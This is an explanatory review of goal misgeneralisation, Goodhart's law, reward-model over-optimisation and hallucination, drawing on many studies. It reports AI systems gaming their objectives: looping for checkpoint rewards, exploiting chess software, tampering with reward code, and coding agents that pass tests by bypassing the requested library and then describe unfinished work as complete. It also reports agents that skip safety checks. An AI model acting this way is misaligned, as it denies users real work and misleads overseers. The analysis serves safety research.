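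A goal can misgeneralise only if training is varied enough to teach skills that still work after the change, and if some $R'$ correlated with $R$ during training diverges from it afterwards. Langosco and colleagues think almost every real-world problem meets both conditions, so whether the goal misgeneralises depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to systems trained without rewards. It also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would get it to do the task well. This excludes an agent that ends up in the wrong place because it can't reach the right one.

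### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters that kill it on contact. The only reward comes from collecting a single coin. A program generates an enormous variety of levels for agents to practise on, but the coin is always at the far right, at the end of the level.

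Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, and the agents learned to reach the end competently. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, so this is a case of underspecification.

The success rate alone would not reveal the failure. *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper named after the game, reports a repeat of the experiment on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand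 wall with the coin in view behind it. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost the same as before.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall that had always stood beside the coin, rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not significantly change them. The actor did not follow the critic's proxy, so training had produced two different proxies in one agent.

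When only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more reliably in tests. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy called for different behaviour. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

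A small share can fail because ignoring it costs the agent so little. Let $\alpha$ be the share of levels that tell the two goals apart, and scale the rewards so that no level is worth more than 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ from its average score. If training stops within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and

$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon,$$

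such an agent can pass as fully trained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this. Their theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. In practice, anyone who adds such levels by hand must first think of what to vary. That is easy in a game with one coin, but Shah and colleagues point out that developers often miss the relevant variety even in image classification.

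### When a means becomes the end

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Even when the cheese's position varied during training, the mouse still relied on location unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is an error only if the trainers meant "line" rather than "yellow thing", and the training did not distinguish between the two.

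Their keys-and-chests game is closer to everyday tasks, because the proxy was something the agent needed. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited its reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

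Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with shields. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points themselves. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, did not make this mistake.

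Shah and colleagues found one of their cases in an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. A bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent during training, and following it was an excellent strategy. When Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed that one too. The agent received its penalties as input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

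"Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) includes a language-model case that involved no rewards. The researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given $6 + 2$, however, it asked "What's 6?" and answered only after the user replied. The instructions said to answer once all the values were known, but every example had included a question first.

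An agent that never stops learning may correct such mistakes only slowly, or not at all. Shah and colleagues tested this with an agent that earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to limit its chopping. In a version where trees could not grow back after the last one fell, the agent never recovered.

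### Why skill can make things worse

The agent that followed the bad guide lost its skill when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that stands still or wanders usually scores 0 or 1 in that game. With its normal view, the agent skilfully followed the bad guide from one penalty to the next and scored far lower than it would have by moving at random.

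They also give a small example in which the arithmetic is easy to check. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, so her score for a flight is

$$-\text{cost} - 5 \times \text{stops} - 3 \times \text{night}.$$

The assistant has learned $\text{cost} - 5 \times \text{stops} + 2 \times \text{night}$, which treats stops correctly but reverses cost and night. Both formulas pick the flights Alice chose, including the one in the first three rows below. The last three rows are a new, invented list of non-stop flights.

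| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past list, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past list | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past list | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| New list | 3 | 0 | no | −3 | 3 |
| New list | 5 | 0 | no | −5 | 5 |
| New list | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

An assistant that chose at random from the new list would average about −7 for Alice. The trained assistant picks the worst flight every time, and giving it more flights to search would only help it find worse ones.

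Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than a loss of capability, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. They seem right about the worst case, but accidents can be terrible too, and a car that loses its skills at speed is dangerous even without a wrong goal. Wrong goals also aren't always harmful. For example, the CoinRun agent still collected more than half the coins.

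The argument is stronger for systems with wider skills. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when that always meant booking restaurants. When she asks for a video call instead, it persuades her to go out by telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus. The assistant can persuade her only because its skills still work, though it is using them to pursue the wrong goal.

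### Is "goal" the right word?

Shah and colleagues count a system as having a goal if it performs some non-trivial task nearly as well as possible. The CoinRun agent qualifies because getting to the end of a level alive takes skill. Their definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it, so they partly accept the sceptic's objection that the agent has no goal, only a habit of pressing "right".

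Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical test, which compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One treats it as an agent aiming at some goal. The other treats it as a "device", which maps each observation to an action with no aim. The path counts as goal-directed if

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

On a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers scripted these paths to imitate each kind of failure, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

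Shah's own experience gives the sceptic a stronger argument. His team suspected that a language model given summaries of news articles as examples might learn that a summary should state facts about the world, and so invent facts when summarising an essay that contained none. As Shah recalls, the model did sometimes make things up, but its behaviour overall was just odd and did not look like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The team also had to adjust the shield game a good deal. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster. The paper warns that examples designed to show the failure are little evidence of how common it is.

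A better check is whether the supposed goal predicts what an agent will do in situations that had no part in suggesting it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours and shapes it had never met. If an agent has something like stable preferences, one number per object should be enough to predict its choices:

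$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Brown and Young fitted the scores $s$ on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents to be so consistent. Shape usually mattered more to these agents than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem. So an agent's preferences can be consistent even when a researcher would have guessed them wrongly from an earlier experiment.

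It is fair to say that agents like these have a "goal" if the word means a short description that predicts their behaviour in new situations. The word doesn't imply that an agent plans ahead or would resist correction. It would not have helped predict the behaviour of the model that wrote odd summaries.

### Language-model agents

Small game-playing networks from 2022 are weak evidence about current systems, which are trained on text about coins, keys and what people generally want. Several experiments from 2026 test language models for the same failure.

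The closest example to CoinRun is in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. When they shuffled the options after training, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the problems right. The same model got 82 per cent right when trained on shuffled options. Some larger Qwen models stayed accurate after training with the answer always at A.

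Unlike the game agents, the models also wrote out their reasoning. An AI judge found that one Qwen model reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then selected a wrong option on about 66 per cent of the questions. A simpler check, which compared the number in the reasoning with the right answer, gave 19 per cent, so the true frequency is uncertain. Either way, the model had kept some mathematical skill that no longer determined its answer. "Choose A" is a poor example of a goal by Shah and colleagues' standard, though, because it takes no skill to carry out.

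*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) separated skill from behaviour more cleanly by deliberately building the failure into a model. The researchers fine-tuned a small model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions. The questions differed only in their labels, so the model had not forgotten how to answer the B questions. The researchers present this as proof that such failures can exist, and don't expect natural ones to look much like it.

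Agents that use software tools can also learn the wrong reason to act. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning came to pick tools based on superficial cues in the prompt, even when the task didn't need them. The effect largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that agents may become more prone to this as they get better at using a tool. Results from the larger Qwen models suggest the opposite, but neither experiment is large enough to settle the question.

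*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. The researchers also tested it with keys that opened nothing, and it was drawn to those too. They conjecture that this comes from the model's training, in which keys usually mean progress in a game. Langosco and colleagues' earlier agent also overvalued keys, but it learned to do so from its rewards, whereas a language model may already associate keys with progress when it starts the task.

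Recent models can also follow a bad guide. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund kept to that goal under pressure. But when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had strayed from the goal, they often strayed too and did not correct course.

The most worrying results come from frontier models with no further training. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a much more serious task, such as changing a payment, where checking would have revealed a problem.

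Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1 per cent of the time. With one, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of episodes, depending on the kind of task, and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent. These agents made the opposite mistake to Gopher, which had seen ten conversations with questions in them and asked one question too many. They had received one request to stop asking and applied it too broadly.

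In CoinRun, researchers had to infer the rule "go right" from the agent's movements, but here the agents had written their overextended rule down. In one note, Sonnet wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". When users had said only to prioritise speed "here", 32 of 575 notes limited the preference to that task. Rewriting the notes more carefully may not be enough to fix this, because the agents also skipped checks in 10 to 60 per cent of episodes when they had the original conversation instead of a note. The breadth of a note also did not consistently predict how often an agent would act unsafely, so readers cannot tell from an agent's stated rule alone how far the agent will extend it.

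## What happens when a system optimises an approximation of a concept?

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though all their rewards were correct. In other cases, the reward itself is flawed. People often cannot compute what they want, so they train the system to score higher on a proxy, something close to what they want.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but it earned rewards at checkpoints, so it learned to loop endlessly and collect those rewards instead of finishing. This is specification gaming, which many researchers also call reward hacking.

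Maier and colleagues also describe reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, that were told to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. Human judgement can also be a faulty proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

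Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. The adage doesn't specify how much worse the measure becomes or whether pursuing it is merely wasteful or does harm, both of which depend on the errors in the proxy.

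### Why high scores overstate true value

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question and a program scores each one. Let $V$ be an answer's true value and $X$ the program's error, so the proxy score is $U = V + X$. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and standard normal, meaning each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program has no overall bias, since its errors average zero.

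Now take an answer with the score $u$. Because $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, their expected values given the score must be equal. They must also add up to $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] + \mathbb{E}[X \mid U = u] = u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of only 2. Errors average +2 among answers with this score, even though they average zero across all answers, because a positive error makes a high score more likely. Only about one in 430 answers that score 4 has a true value of 4 or more.

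An optimiser picks the answer with the highest score, and error raises the score as much as true value does, so searching through more answers selects larger errors on average. Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The best-scoring of 10 answers has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the expected gap between score and true value roughly doubles.

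A more accurate scoring program narrows the gap. Gao and colleagues give the general formula for independent normal errors, in which the share of the score that reflects true value is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true value, an answer's expected true value is 0.8 times its score, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 3.2.

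In this model, a harder search still finds better answers, but their true value rises less than their scores do. Among the highest-scoring answers, the score also becomes a poor guide to which is best. The correlation between score and true value is about 0.71 across all answers, but about 0.27 among those that score above 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for normal variables this correlation falls to zero as the score threshold rises, even when the error and the true value are correlated. They call this case "benign" because the true value keeps growing.

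### Errors with heavy tails

Large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but some errors follow distributions in which they are more common. For example, a bug in a game's scoring might give a million points to any player who finds it. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

If the true value is still standard normal, but the chance that the error exceeds $x$ falls as $1/x^3$ for large $x$, nearly every answer that scores 20 is an ordinary one with an error of about 20. An answer could also score 20 with a true value of 10 and an error of 10, but a true value above 10 has a probability of about 8 in $10^{24}$, whereas errors above 20 are only eight times rarer than errors above 10. The expected true value is about 0.2 for an answer that scores 20 and about 0.04 for one that scores 100, so raising the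 score from 20 to 100 makes the answer slightly worse on average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error and the true value are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

In the limit, then, choosing only the highest scores does no better than choosing at random. But they also prove that if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

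Developers commonly try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving too far from the one they started with. They measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities that the new and the original model assign to the output $x$. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty.

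Suppose the original model produces an output with a reward of 1,000 once in a billion times, in line with the $1/x^3$ rule. A new model that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by 10 at a divergence of about 0.15. Outputs with a reward of a million are rarer, at one in $10^{18}$, but the new model needs to produce them only once in 100,000 times for the same gain, at a divergence of about 0.0003. With ever rarer, higher-reward outputs, the penalty can shrink towards zero while the gain in reward stays the same, and the true value need not improve.

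Optimising an approximation can do harm as well as waste effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm arises easily when the measure's errors are largest where the true value is lowest. The CoastRunners boat, for example, raised its score by looping through checkpoints, which kept it from heading for the finish.

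Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a mathematical example in which the true value is never below zero and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true value is small. With one choice of parameters, the true value averages 1 across all candidates but only about 0.0001 among those with a proxy score above 100. A somewhat lighter tail makes the true value fall faster in their example, so the outcome depends on how the error and the true value are related as well as on the weight of the tail.

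There is little evidence on which of these cases real systems resemble. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (1.4 and 7 billion parameters), which score text as a stand-in for human judgement. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. But the models were small, and some of the researchers' theorems assume that errors don't depend on true value, though the researchers think they probably do in practice.

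Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Nobody can write down the true goal as a formula, so nobody can check the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. They therefore want to limit optimisation. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst case the most likely one. Experiments that measure how quickly a proxy fails are more informative.

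### Reward models and the point of over-optimisation

Developers often train a reward model on human raters' comparisons of answers, then optimise a chatbot against its predictions. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far this optimisation can go before the chatbot gets worse. Measuring that accurately with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

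They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the best proxy score. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

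where $\alpha$ reflects the initial gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, where all the optimisation has achieved nothing. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve,

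$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

on which the gold score rises and falls more slowly.

Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause of the fall is optimisation pushing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Independent normal errors cannot explain it, because with them the true value always rises along with the proxy. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher everywhere. Optimisation then makes answers longer, well past the point where length helps. The team had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

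The reward model relies on the same kind of shortcut as a classifier that recognises cows by the grass. The classifier fails only when somebody shows it an unusual case, such as a cow on a beach. But a system trained to maximise the reward model's score produces unusual cases itself, because they score highest. A proxy can therefore pass every test on ordinary answers and still fail soon after training begins to use it.

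Larger proxies were more reliable under optimisation, as were those trained on more data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The chatbot's size mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

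Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length during training did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

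Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to the picture. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, letting the chatbot move further from the original model can improve it. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, the comparisons can't support any more improvement, and further optimisation risks making the chatbot worse. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

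They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

All these experiments use one AI model's judgement as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. The robot hand that seemed to grasp the ball exploited that gap, and a perfect model of the raters' choices would have rewarded it too.

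### Two coding agents and 222 hidden tests

A system that optimises a proxy can miss the intended goal even when every check in the proxy is correct. In the Microsoft study *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave coding agents a working data table written for React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to rebuild it for Angular, another framework, as a library of components that other programmers could use in their own pages. The instructions specified standalone building blocks, "not as monolithic demos".

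The researchers scored the results with 222 automated tests, which clicked, sorted and scrolled in a browser. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. The original React table passed all 222.

The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them any number of times but was warned to use them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had the tests but no warning. Agents with access could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

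Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library or its own code for each of the table's four main functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. The tests did not measure this.

| Agent | Access to tests | Scores out of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
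| Claude Opus 4.7 | without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents without the tests built real but incomplete libraries. Agents with the tests got almost perfect scores, but in seven of the twelve runs the demo implemented at least one function itself instead of using the library. Of the 20 functions affected, 12 had working code in the library that the demo never called, and 8 had no working library code. One GPT run delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a proper library.

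To confirm that the code was unused, the researchers disabled it and reran the relevant tests. The score stayed the same in all 12 cases. They also disabled three functions whose demos did use the library. The number of passed tests fell from 29 to 17 for resizing, and for keyboard navigation from 34 to 19 in one run and from 34 to 27 in another.

Some of the agents' notes are consistent with this. One GPT run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the testing software. Another listed its selection, sorting and sizing services as finished work, although its demo used none of them. Even the Claude runs that still used their libraries left out other things the tests did not cover. Every Claude run without access wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests and a manifest for publishing the library, but none of the six runs with access did either.

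Eighteen runs on one task is a small sample. Ma and colleagues reply that a single well-controlled case can show that a failure exists and how it works, and they leave open how common it is. That is fair, but the comparisons between conditions are weaker evidence. Claude bypassed its library in two runs, both without the warning, but if the warning made no difference, both would still fall in that group by chance one time in five. The prompt without the warning also differed in other ways.

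The experiment's design also partly explains the contrast with the runs that had no access. Those runs left no demo for the tests to use, so the researchers wrote sample pages and connected them to each library. An agent in these runs could leave code out of its library, but it had no demo of its own in which to bypass the library.

The researchers use the term "building to the test" for a failure in which an agent passes the tests without cheating but doesn't deliver what the user asked for. They don't call it reward hacking because, they say, most accounts of reward hacking involve a proxy that is misspecified or leaks its answers. In this case, a correct library would have passed all the tests, the agents couldn't read the test code, and no prompt made passing the tests the goal.

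They are less sure whether it is a failure of integrity or of competence. The agents' remarks about aiming at the tests suggest a failure of integrity. But their final messages described complete libraries that did not exist or did not work, which could mean that the agents failed to notice the difference between what they described and what they had built.

### Specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation?

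*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for making very capable AI systems safe. It traces misaligned behaviour to two sources. In specification gaming, the specification rewards something its designers do not want. In goal misgeneralisation, several goals fit the training data and the system learns the wrong one.

In a simple case, applying the original scoring rule to the bad behaviour shows whether the fault lies in the rule or in the training. The looping boat gets a high score, so its rule was wrong. The rule behind OpenAI's goblins was also wrong, because it gave high scores to metaphors about creatures. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, so its rule was right, but the training levels failed to show the agent what the rule rewarded.

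The answer can depend on what one counts as the specification. For the chatbot that writes pages where a sentence would do, every human comparison could have been correct, with the better answer in each pair also happening to be the longer one. The reward model would then have learned that longer is better, and the chatbot would have learned to write at length.

When a chatbot pads its answers because its reward model scores longer answers higher, the same failure can be described as specification gaming or as misgeneralisation, depending on what counts as the specification. If the specification is the reward model's score, it is incorrect because it rewards padding, and the chatbot has gamed it. If the specification is the set of human comparisons used to train the reward model, nothing in it is incorrect, but the comparisons don't establish whether quality or length mattered. The reward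 model learned to favour length, which is misgeneralisation.

Maier and colleagues also note, more generally, that learning from a finite sample can itself count as a source of misspecification, because the sample defines the objective for only some of the possible inputs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also describe the two sources combining. In one experiment they cite, models trained where they could get away with small forms of gaming, such as flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

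The distinction still helps developers choose a repair, as long as they say which specification they mean. More training against the same reward model would make the chatbot's answers longer, so developers have to correct the reward model or stop training sooner. To correct it, they need comparisons in which a short answer is preferred to a long one.

The obvious fix for Microsoft's coding agents is to add a test that fails when the demo bypasses the library. That would be enough if these 222 tests were the only problem. But the agents may have learned to treat passing the tests as the whole job, because it coincided with doing the job in their earlier training tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest this kind of training as a possible cause but do not establish that it is. If it is, the extra test would stop the demo from bypassing the library, but the agents would still neglect whatever else nobody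 had thought to check, as Claude did with its manifests and its own tests.

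## Why do language models state things they have no basis for?

Some of Microsoft's coding agents finished by describing libraries that did not exist. Language models also invent birthdays, books and court cases. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 because their legal research contained invented cases they believed were real.

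In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. Every answer was a real date in the requested format, so the model had learned what an answer to a birthday question looks like, but not Kalai's birthday. The pattern "this person was born on that date" can take any name, but the training text supports it for only some names. The model applied the pattern to a name for which it had no date.

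### Producing true statements and recognising them

False text in the training data can cause false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would make errors even if every sentence it trained on were true. They prove that a model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors will usually be bad at producing valid statements.

Take a finite set of plausible statements, made up of a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Pretraining gives the model a probability $\hat{p}(x)$ of producing each statement $x$. Now set a test. Half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, which accepts a statement as valid if

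$$\hat{p}(x) > \frac{1}{|E|}$$

and rejects it otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ be the share of items the judge gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

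The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with probability above $1/|E|$. The statement appears in the test with probability only $1/(2|E|)$, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

The judge can also reject true statements. Suppose these make up 30 per cent of the training text. They then make up 15 per cent of the test, because only half the test items are valid. A perfectly calibrated model also gives 30 per cent of its probability to the statements the judge rejects. Each of those statements has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and at most $|V|$ of them are true, so the true ones have a combined probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. When errors far outnumber truths, nearly all of the 30 per cent therefore goes to false statements.

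The bound is nearly exact for a single birthday that never appears in training. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A calibrated model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. By the theorem, the error rate is at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73 per cent. The true rate, 364/365, is also 99.73 per cent to two decimal places.

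Pretraining should make a model calibrated, because it rewards better predictions of the training text. If the accepted statements had too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve those predictions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

The theorem predicts few errors where the test is easy. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad, and large models rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this with labeling pet photos. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm could label them with the pet's birthday.

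### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala estimate how many facts of a given kind a model will be missing, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains many mentions of people's birthdays, and one mention is removed at random. The chance that the remaining text lacks that person's birthday equals the share of mentions that were the only one for that person. That share is therefore a good estimate of how often the next mention from outside the training text will be of a birthday that the training text lacks.

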